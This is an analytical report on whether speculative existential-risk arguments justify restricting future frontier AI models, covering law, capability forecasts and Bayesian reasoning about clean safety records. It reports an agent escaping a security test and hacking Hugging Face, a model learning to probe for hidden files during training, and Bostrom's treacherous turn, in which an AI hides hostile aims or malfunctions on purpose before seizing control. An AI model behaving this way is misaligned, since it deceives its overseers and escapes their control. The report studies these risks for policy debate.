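# Whether existential-risk arguments justify restricting future AI models while present models seem harmless

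## The question and the terms it needs

Existential-risk arguments for restricting artificial intelligence hold that systems not yet built could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and that governments should therefore limit such systems before anyone releases or even trains them. The arguments concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models (able to do many kinds of task) at or near the highest level of ability reached so far. Unlike most cases for regulation, these arguments do not rest on a record of damage. A government that accepted them would restrict a model because of what it or its successors might do, even if the model had hurt nobody. Critics answer that rules should follow harms that people can observe, and that forecasts of extinction are too uncertain to base laws on.

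Worry about existential risk from AI dates from the early days of computing, when Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) recount this history in the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence that drew on more than 100 experts. The worry was in the news again in September 2026, when the head of the AI company Anthropic said that the industry should slow down (Associated Press, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, 2026).

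### From training to release

A developer builds a model in stages, and a restriction can apply at any of them. Pre-training is the longest and most expensive stage. Tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips spend weeks or months processing enormous amounts of text, images or sound and adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. In post-training, which follows, the developer rewards outputs it wants and penalises those it does not, testing the model between rounds until the results are good enough. The developer then adds the surrounding software, such as a chat window, filters and tools for browsing or running code. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

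Deployment means putting a trained model to use, and the first users are usually the developer's own staff. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes companies that rely on their strongest models to write code, produce training data and evaluate other models. Anthropic used its Mythos model widely in-house during the later stages of the model's development, and staff reported an average fourfold gain in productivity from a preview version. A model used this way has access that no customer has. If it were faulty or compromised, it could distort safety research, plant weaknesses in code or corrupt the data that trains its successors.

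"Before release" and "before use" are different moments, but legal language does not always separate them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal deployment, found that in most cases the word "deploy" could cover more than public release. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, defines deploying a model more narrowly, as making it available to a third party, and sets separate duties for internal use (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

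Developers can give outsiders different degrees of access to a model. A developer can offer the model only through its own app, let other companies' software send it requests, or let customers train it further. In all these cases the weights stay on machines that the developer controls, so it can watch for abuse, repair faults and withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run them privately. This lets researchers with small budgets study the model, speakers of neglected languages adapt it, and hospitals use it without sending records to another firm.

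Releasing a model's weights also cannot be undone. Bengio and colleagues point out that a hosting site can take down its copy, which deters casual users, but nobody can delete the copies already stored elsewhere. Further training can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot make users install a fix. A regulator who discovers a danger in a closed model can order the company to switch it off, but nobody could carry out such an order for an open-weight model. The regulator would be in much the same position if someone stole a closed model's weights.

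### The range of restrictions

In this report, a restriction is any binding limit on training, using or releasing a model. A duty to report is not quite a restriction, because it requires the developer to disclose information but doesn't limit the model, though most existing law starts there. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and send the state a summary of the risks from internal use, by default every three months. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Dunne's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that the Illinois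 law also requires an independent audit of a company's safety practices, which no other American jurisdiction required when the law was signed in July.

Compulsory testing before release is the mildest true restriction. How severe it is depends on what happens when a model fails. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three proposals before the US Congress in December 2026, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model is released, in effect a licence. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal as well as external deployment. Testing before internal deployment matters a good deal if the feared harm could begin inside the laboratory.

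The next restriction is limited access, which allows the model to be used only by approved people or through channels the developer can monitor. It usually takes the form of staged release, in which more people get access as evidence comes in. A ban on open release is harsher in one respect, because it permanently rules out a whole way of distributing models. It would barely affect a company that sells access to a closed model, but a company that gives its weights away would have to change its business.

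All of these measures let the developer build the model, but limits on pace might not. Pacing slows the development of stronger models without stopping it, and a pause stops it for a time. Hashim and colleagues identify the SAFE AI Act as the first bill to address pacing directly. It would allow CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, to limit how fast companies' AI capabilities grow or what goes into developing them, and to require a set level of human oversight. The centre could in effect forbid fully automated AI research. The strictest measure is a ban on training any model above some level. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

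Any measure needs a trigger, the measurable condition that brings it into force. Training compute is convenient because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. Test results are better evidence of danger, but developers can't get them until there is a model to test.

### Existential risk, catastrophe, misuse and loss of control

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Because the loss must be permanent, a catastrophe that killed millions would not be existential if the survivors rebuilt.

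Laws use much lower thresholds. Under SB 53, a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Extinction would kill over a hundred million times as many people. Evidence that a model could help cause a 50-death incident may fully justify a rule about such incidents, but it is very limited evidence about extinction. A law written for such incidents may also do nothing to prevent extinction.

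Harms differ in source as well as size. Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system as a tool, for fraud, cyberattacks or weapons. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot stop or correct them. According to Bengio and colleagues, loss of control would require a system with the necessary abilities, such as deceiving its overseers and carrying out long plans, a propensity to use them against human wishes, and a deployment that gives it the access and permissions to do damage. A customer-service chatbot would have fewer opportunities to do damage than a system with full access to a cloud-computing account.

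Alignment, the degree to which a model pursues what its developers and users intend, is a matter of propensity. It can fail even when nobody intends harm. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. The agent looked perfectly aligned while the coin stayed there, but when the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

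Misuse and loss of control can overlap, since a person could deliberately instruct a system to escape control, but they call for different protections. Screening users and refusing dangerous requests protect against misuse but do little against a system whose own aims are harmful. Existential-risk arguments rest mostly on loss of control, and experts disagree about that risk. Some think human extinction is a plausible outcome. Others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would catch the dangerous behaviour in time.

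### Three meanings of "seems harmless"

People who call present models harmless may be making any of three claims.

- **No serious harm has been observed.** This describes a record. Its worth depends on how long people have used the models, in what settings, and how hard anyone has looked.
- **The model could not do great harm.** This is a claim about ability. A model may be incapable of catastrophe even if its aims are thoroughly bad.
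- **The model could do great harm but does not.** Here the ability is present and something holds it back.

The claims support different conclusions about the future. A clean record could result from either incapacity or restraint, so it doesn't by itself explain why a model has caused no harm. Incapacity is reassuring today, but only until a later model gains the missing ability. Restraint in a capable model is the most encouraging of the three, provided its cause is known. If the model is well aligned, its successors may be too. If it merely lacked access, or if filters and human overseers stopped it, the good behaviour will last only as long as those conditions do. Tests cannot always identify the cause, because models increasingly distinguish a test from real use.

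Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, which is a claim about ability. They drew on evidence published before December 2025 and added that the relevant abilities were improving. They also recorded a good deal of misuse, which this judgement did not cover.

### The argument and its rival

With these distinctions in hand, the case for restricting future models comes down to five premises:

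1. Later models will be able to do existential harm.
2. The good record of present models is weak evidence about later ones.
3. The stakes warrant action at the probabilities in question.
4. Waiting for proof risks being too late.
5. A restriction can be aimed at the right models, works, and costs less than it saves.

These claims would imply that governments should restrict certain future models now, or at least decide now what will trigger a restriction.

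Few people are certain of the opening premise, so the premise about stakes is put in terms of probabilities. The premise about stakes is also the only one that is mainly a value judgement, about how large a chance of extinction a society should tolerate and what it should give up to reduce that chance. The premise about the good record only rules out treating present good behaviour as a reason not to fear later models, so somebody could accept it and still see no grounds for alarm.

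The premise about waiting rests on what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. A government that acts early may lock in useless or harmful rules, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed. Option value, the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known, applies to both acting early and waiting. An open-weight model that is held back can still be released later, but once released it can no longer be held back. Yet a legislature that delays a law also keeps the chance to write a better one.

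Stricter restrictions need stronger premises. A testing requirement is a small enough burden that a modest chance of danger might justify it, and it would also catch some ordinary hazards. A ban on training gives up every benefit the model would have brought, so it needs all five premises in a strong form. An objection that defeats the case for a ban may therefore not defeat the case for required testing.

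The rival view is that rules should be based on observed harms and misuse. Criminals already use AI for scams, blackmail and sexual images of people who never consented, and state-linked attackers use it in hacking, so someone who holds this view may want strict laws on all of these uses. They may also accept that existential harm is possible, but they want evidence before restriction. The natural measure for this view is marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. SB 53 applies a version of this measure by excluding dangerous information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form. A weakness of the measure, which Bengio and colleagues identify, is that a series of releases, each adding a little risk, can add up to a large increase that nobody approved in any single decision.

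The two camps can agree on many practical measures, including incident reports and tests of whether a model helps people make weapons. They disagree about a model that is stronger than any before it, has a clean record and has passed the available tests. The rival view holds that nothing yet justifies restricting it, while the existential-risk view holds that the clean record is little evidence of safety and that the developer should have to show the model is safe.

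By late 2026, even the claim that present models were harmless was in dispute. OpenAI had admitted in July that one of its agents escaped a security test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face (Cameron, 2026, *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*). One of the models involved was still unreleased (Alspach, 2026, *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*). In September, a coalition of advocacy groups told the leaders of the US Senate in a letter that the most advanced systems already posed "plausibly existential" risks (ARI, 2026).

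## Forecasting what future models will be able to do

The argument's first premise is that later models will be able to cause existential harm. Nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, so the premise rests on forecasts. Forecasters usually pick a measurable ability, record how successive models score on it, fit a curve to the scores and extend it past the newest model. They then estimate which dangerous tasks a model with the projected score could do. Fitting and extending the curve is ordinary statistics, but deciding what a given score would let a model do in the world takes much more judgement, and forecasters have far less data to guide it.

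### METR's time horizon

The best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR rates the difficulty of a task by how long a human expert needs for it. It rates a model by the length of task that the model completes half the time, the model's 50% time horizon. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled contractors attempt most of the tasks first, and METR averages their successful times. The AI model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. One way to write the curve is

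p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a human t hours, b sets how steeply the curve falls, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the problem, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours and somebody who knew the project could do faster.

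By May 2026 the strongest models had become too capable for METR's tasks, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's update, which added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In January, METR (2026) had estimated longer doubling times of 196 days for the whole period since 2019 and 131 days for models since 2023.

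If the horizon is 40 hours today and keeps doubling every d months, it will be 40 × 2^(m/d) hours after m months. The table applies this formula to each of the three doubling times and shows how long the horizon would take to reach 2,000 hours, about one person's working year.

| Doubling time | Horizon after 12 months | Time to reach 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | about 400 hours | 20 months |
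| 131 days | about 280 hours | 2 years |
| 196 days | about 145 hours | 3 years |

An error in the starting value affects the forecast less than the choice of doubling time does. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the older data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error in those times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 shifts the forecast date by about four months. The choice between the fastest and slowest doubling times shifts it by well over a year.

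Measuring progress by task length has other weaknesses. METR's January task set used measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimates for the rest. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that multiplying task length by the same factor does not always increase difficulty by the same amount. Tasks of 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks of two minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the early progress may therefore have been fast because difficulty increased little over that range.

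The forecasting record is mixed too. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with 40 hours at the optimistic end. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, raised the guess to more than 100 hours. In November METR reported a horizon of a working week, well above the first guess and below the second, though it had changed its tasks in between. Cotra also doubted that the measure would stay meaningful. A year-long software project is mostly a collection of shorter tasks, so a team of AI agents that could reliably manage two-week tasks might complete much of it, though someone or something would still need to keep track of the whole project.

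### What falling loss says about ability

Evaluators can measure a model's time horizon only once the model is ready to use, but its pretraining loss is available earlier. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text, and its loss is its average error on text it has not seen. If the model gave probability p to the piece that came next, the error is −ln p. Developers often quote perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 3 means that the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among three equally likely pieces of text.

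In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss (log-perplexity) of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5 in 2022, all measured on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. The annual improvement in perplexity rose from about 2% to about 14%. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the size of a training run, would suggest a slowdown instead.

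Falling loss is evidence of a better model. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. But Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of post-training. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in what they can do. A sevenfold change in the rate at which loss falls also does not mean that ability is growing seven times faster, because nobody has a fixed way to convert one into the other.

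OpenAI's loss figures left their old trend, while two indexes of ability, ECI and MCI, stayed on theirs. METR has suggested that models differ in how well they use longer outputs, which might explain the discrepancy. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes this as a hypothesis from a lightly reviewed research note.

In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers a simpler explanation for the drop. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then made two years of delayed progress at once. If that is right, the steep line reflects a company catching up, and a forecaster who extended it through 2027 would expect far too much progress. The data cannot yet rule this out because they cover less than a year of one company's models.

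### From failing every time to succeeding every time

Steady progress can produce an abrupt change in what a model accomplishes, because many dangerous tasks fail if any step fails. Suppose such a task has 50 steps. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish the task about 0.5% of the time. At 99% per step, it will finish about 60% of the time.

Tests of hacking ability in 2026 showed a change of this kind. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks and tests whether a model can break into them without human help. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI then built harder networks, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results for the hardest, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted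 way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run that finished.

AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and its chief executive said the institute had expected it to hold for much longer. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the counts as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The median success took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

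The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, the simulation had no security team, and a setup error gave the models a head start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly concludes that the result does not show that a member of the public could direct the released model to break into a real company's network. For a forecast of ability, the missing safeguards matter less than the missing security team. Someone who stole the model could also remove its safeguards, but a real company might notice an intruder and shut it out.

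A model that never completes a task may be years away from doing so or only one version away, and a pass-or-fail score is the same in both cases. A regulator who had taken GPT-5.6 Sol's failures as proof that the danger was distant would have been wrong about the next generation. Partial scores and a series of increasingly difficult tests would help, although AISI had built such a series and was still surprised.

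### Whether progress will feed on itself

The forecasts with the shortest timelines add a feedback loop, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps more. METR examined this at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. According to the summary by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that ability was advancing about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own work on research probably accounted for most of the change. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop a further acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

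Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

The public figures also have a less dramatic possible explanation. nostalgebraist observes (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, begun in 2024) that progress in OpenAI's models sped up about twofold in 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up once by a similar amount, but in late 2025. Each company may have gained once from the same new method, Anthropic later than OpenAI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also places an acceleration around the time reasoning models appeared, but found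 none in one of the four measures it examined. That measure gives a model no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code, conditions that recent training has not focused on.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks METR's assessment strongly supports the conclusion that AI will soon do all AI research, but only moderately supports the conclusion that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. Readers of the assessment tended to treat these conclusions as one. For progress to keep accelerating, better models must supply more research labour, that labour must lead to more effective research even if the supply of chips does not grow, and the research must produce still better models. The recent doubling is evidence against the view that a shortage of computing power makes extra labour nearly useless, but a shortage could still slow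 progress later. Even if progress does not keep accelerating, Davidson expects full automation to make it two to three times faster.

### Reasons to expect less

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues treated three paths to 2030 as plausible. Progress could level off, for instance because data or energy runs short. It could continue at its recent pace, or accelerate if AI speeds up AI research. Measurements since then make an early plateau look less likely, but they cover only months, and a shortage of power or chips could still slow progress before 2030.

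METR's tests also may not represent most work. Their tasks are self-contained and have answers that a computer can check, whereas most work depends on context and on other people's opinion of the result. In March 2026 METR found that human maintainers would have rejected about half of the code changes that recent AI agents had written and that had passed a standard test (METR, *Notes*). The November update included tasks that call for more judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) links this weakness to reinforcement learning, which works best where a computer can check whether the model succeeded.

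Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the gap between AI models' test performance and their performance in real work. OpenAI and Google have published figures on how their own staff use AI. These can be used to estimate a model's horizon, the length of real task it completes 80% of the time. Naam compared these estimates with horizons inferred from the same models' general test scores. The inferred horizons were 33 times longer than the real ones at OpenAI and 41 times longer at Google. For the best model available at the start of September, the inferred horizon was 26.7 hours, while the companies' own figures correspond to roughly 10 minutes. The comparison has weaknesses, some of which Naam discusses. The inferred horizons are converted from other scores, Anthropic may be ahead of both companies, and staff may sometimes ask for things that cannot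 be done.

If performance on real work doubles every 3.6 months, as performance on the tests does, the 33-fold gap is about five doublings, and real work lags the tests by a year and a half. That would delay the first premise without refuting it. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied, which suggests the lag is growing. Five months of data from one company cannot settle whether the lag is steady or growing, and measurements of performance on real work are probably the most useful thing for AI companies to keep publishing.

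Informed people interpret this evidence very differently. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel had expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade, but AI's rapid progress in mathematics did much to change that view. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. Yet Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that a self-reinforcing burst of progress would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Although they disagree about what is most likely, both think very capable systems could exist within a few years.

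### From great ability to existential harm

Even if the shorter forecasts are right and AI surpasses the best human experts in every field by 2030, it does not follow that AI could end humanity or permanently take power from it. Writers often give this step a sentence at most. Mowshowitz, for example, writes that progress as fast as the extrapolation suggests would be "likely to cause everyone to die". METR's measurements are evidence of how fast AI is progressing, but not of whether that progress would kill people.

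To do existential harm, an AI system that broke free of human control would still need money, machines, weapons or people willing to act for it. It would have to prevail over governments and companies that noticed, and they would have capable AI of their own. To cause extinction, it would have to reach people everywhere, including those on remote islands. Permanent disempowerment would not require killing anybody, but the system would have to hold power indefinitely, and so keep its power stations and chip factories running whether or not people cooperated. No existing test measures most of this. Breaking into a simulated network is at most an early step towards getting resources.

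People who expect the worst reply that expert-level AI, unlike one clever person, could run as a vast number of copies at high speed and use the best available scientific and political skill to get whatever it lacked. They add that it may not have to seize much, because companies and armies will hand over control of important systems for speed and profit. Sceptics think that factories, laboratories and institutions would hold back even a brilliant system, and that smaller disasters would come first and people would respond to them. These sceptics include proponents of "AI as Normal Technology", who expect AI to spread through society slowly. The two sides disagree about how much intelligence can achieve without long trial and error in the physical world, whether AI will help defenders as much as attackers, and how much warning there would be.

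For the Forecasting Research Institute's study *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues had 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics discuss the risk over eight weeks. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. These numbers are shaky because nobody can check them against a record of past extinctions, but a gap of more than a hundredfold after two months of discussion is still informative. Different expectations about the next few years explained little of the gap. The participants differed more about the longer run and about how readily the world changes. Their estimates for the next thousand years were much closer, with the worried group putting the chance of an extremely bad outcome from AI at about 40% and the sceptics at about 30%.

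These forecasts predate the models of 2026, which may have changed some participants' views. The most informative near-term question the researchers found was whether independent evaluators would conclude by 2030 that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even answering it would have closed only a small part of the gap between the participants' forecasts.

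## What harmless behaviour today shows about later models

The argument's second premise is that the absence of great harm from successive generations of models is only a weak reason to trust the next. Forecasts of ability don't show whether a model that could overpower people would try to, and the obvious evidence on that question is how existing models behave.

### Why good behaviour may not carry over

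A model may have done no harm simply because it lacked the ability. Its behaviour is informative only when it has both the ability and the opportunity to do harm.

Good behaviour may also depend on conditions that later change, as it did for the coin-collecting agent. A model that behaves well while a person reads each of its replies might act differently if it worked alone for days with access to other computers. Models can often distinguish tests from real use, so a good test result may not predict behaviour after release.

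Later training can also change a model's aims. Developers reward each new model for success at longer and harder tasks, and these rewards can teach habits nobody wanted. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes this in a training run that contributed to one of the company's research models. As the run went on, the model searched more often for hidden files and probed the limits of its tools, and training then reinforced the behaviour. Someone who tested the model early in that run would probably have expected it to behave better than it later did.

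### How much a clean record should change a forecast

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much these doubts matter. Let C be the claim that the successors of present models would be catastrophic once they were capable enough, and let R be the fact that present models have a clean record. Then

P(C given R) = P(R given C) × P(C) / [P(R given C) × P(C) + P(R given not C) × P(not C)]

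Suppose someone puts the probability of C at 20% before looking at the record. Suppose also that present models are so weak that they would look harmless 90% of the time even if C were true, and that they would always look harmless if C were false. By the formula, the clean record lowers the probability of C only slightly, from 20% to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.80), or about 18%.

Now suppose that present models are capable enough for bad aims to show, so that they would look harmless only 20% of the time if C were true. Given the same clean record, the probability of C is now 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.80), or about 5%. A clean record is therefore stronger evidence against C when models are more capable, and the second premise is strongest when models are weak. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes a similar view of the models of 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he compares trying to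 address alignment risks at that stage to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

These percentages are invented, and the result depends heavily on the starting estimate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the worried group put the risk at 20% and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The more informative clean record would lower those estimates to about 5% and 0.02%. Both groups would have good reason to worry less, but their estimates would still differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

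### The treacherous turn

The 5% result assumes that a capable model with bad aims would usually reveal them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known reason to doubt this in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In an extract published online as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, Bostrom imagines years in which machines become safer as they become smarter. Driverless cars crash less, and military robots kill fewer bystanders. Researchers then build a general AI and test it in a sealed environment, where it also behaves better as it grows more intelligent. These results encourage them to release it, and it then turns against them.

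Bostrom argues that a weak AI system with hostile aims does best by cooperating, because people would shut it down or alter it if it showed hostility. Once nobody can stop it, it no longer has that reason to cooperate and may turn against people, which Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn". He concludes that making a system smarter can make it safer up to a point and more dangerous after that.

In the Bayesian example, a model that could hide its aims perfectly would look harmless 100% of the time whether or not C were true, so its clean record would leave the 20% unchanged. Greater ability makes a clean record more informative by giving a model more chances to show bad aims, but less informative by making the model better at hiding them. The most informative models are able to do visible harm but still bad at hiding their aims.

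An AI can make a treacherous turn without a long deception beforehand. Bostrom describes an AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do that only by being useful and pleasant, but later it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. Its goal has not changed, and until then it had nothing to hide. Bostrom also imagines an AI that malfunctions on purpose, in a way that teaches its engineers a false lesson and leads them to trust the next system too much.

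In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, the legal scholar John Danaher compares Bostrom's argument to one in the philosophy of religion. Sceptical theists hold that suffering which looks pointless is poor evidence against God, because humans cannot know what purposes it might serve. Bostrom's argument likewise implies that we cannot infer that an AI is benevolent because it seems so. Danaher sees a difficulty with this reasoning. If an AI could also pretend to be stupid, then for all anyone knows a dangerous one already exists, and his examples are a self-driving car and IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson.

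Danaher thinks this may show that the argument is absurd, like David Hume's point that past sunrises do not prove the sun will rise tomorrow, which everyone rightly ignores in daily life. But if the possibility deserves to be taken seriously, he thinks people should be far more worried than Bostrom is and should stop AI research altogether. Danaher concludes that the debate needs a better standard for deciding which mere possibilities matter.

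Evaluators can estimate how likely a model is to be deceiving them, because sustained deception takes skills they can look for directly, such as planning far ahead and keeping a story consistent. A 2015 self-driving car almost certainly had none of these skills. A model could also hide them, but it would have to see the need to do so before anyone noticed them. Bostrom accepts that there may be a period, possibly brief, before an AI thinks of deceiving people. The treacherous turn is therefore a good reason to distrust the clean record of a model that can plan and deceive well, but not the record of every machine.

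### No second attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make a related argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They divide AI development into the time before and the time after AI becomes able to kill everyone. Before that point, people can watch a system fail, correct it and try again, but after it a failure kills the people who would have learned from it. Engineers therefore have to do all their testing beforehand, and everything they learn from it has to remain true once AI has that ability.

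In a LessWrong discussion of the post *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, one participant reproduced an illustration by the book's authors. Suppose you want to know whether your co-worker Bob would make a safe dictator, so you let him play at being dictator of your town. The townspeople are watching and can still beat him up, so his good conduct shows little about what he would do with an army. Similarly, an AI in a laboratory has no realistic chance of taking over, and no test can safely give it one.

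This argument does not require the AI to lie. Bob may sincerely intend to behave well, then change his mind when he gets the army. Even a perfect lie detector test would not show how he will behave if he took it before he changed his mind. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a well-developed theory of how an AI thinks might let researchers predict what it would do with real power, but they say the field has no such theory.

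Engineers sometimes face the same problem with spacecraft. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* cites the Mars Observer, a probe that cost $813 million. Controllers lost contact with it after 330 days of flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The most likely explanation is that fuel vapours leaked into its pipes during the flight and exploded when the engine restarted. Its builders understood rockets far better than anyone understands AI models, but they could not send anyone to repair it.

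The analogy assumes that the change from before to after makes a relevant difference. One participant in the LessWrong discussion challenged this, noting that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, although nobody has tested it there. Another replied that gaining the ability to take over confidently is different, because it gives the system a reason to rebel that it did not have before. That is plausible for a system with lasting aims that conflict with people's, but less clear for one without such aims, so the argument alone cannot establish that later models will be dangerous.

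### The reply from gradual progress

In the fullest reply in the discussion, a participant who works on alignment argues that developers do not go straight from a mock dictator to a real one. They release a long sequence of models, each a little more capable than the last, and people trust each with a little more. Bob does an intern's work, then a junior employee's, then manages a team of other Bobs. Later he becomes mayor of a town and then runs a province. Each job is real and has consequences, and people learn something from each about how he would do the next.

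For catastrophe to come without warning, every model in the sequence would have to hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. One model would have to acquire a secret aim that only a takeover could satisfy, and identify with future models closely enough to wait for one of them to act. The participant finds this very unlikely. A tendency to act covertly might grow from one generation to the next, but it would cause smaller failures first. An AI can do many bad things before it can take over the world, and the abilities needed for a takeover, such as hacking and making biological weapons, would probably arrive at different times.

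This reply depends on public use exposing faults that laboratory tests miss. Researchers test for the faults they have thought of, whereas the public gives a model many jobs that nobody planned for. The participant expects people to meet a missed fault in ordinary use well before a model with the same fault could kill everyone. If a catastrophe still happened, humanity would have had "many shots and missed them all", rather than only one.

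The Bayesian example shows why several harmless generations can be stronger evidence than one. If two generations each had only a 20% chance of looking harmless when C was true, and the two results were independent, two clean records would reduce the probability of C from 20% to about 1%. But the results are unlikely to be independent, because developers train successive models by similar methods and examine them with similar tests, so a fault that escapes notice in one is likely to escape notice in the next. If the second model were certain to look harmless whenever the first did, its clean record would add no evidence.

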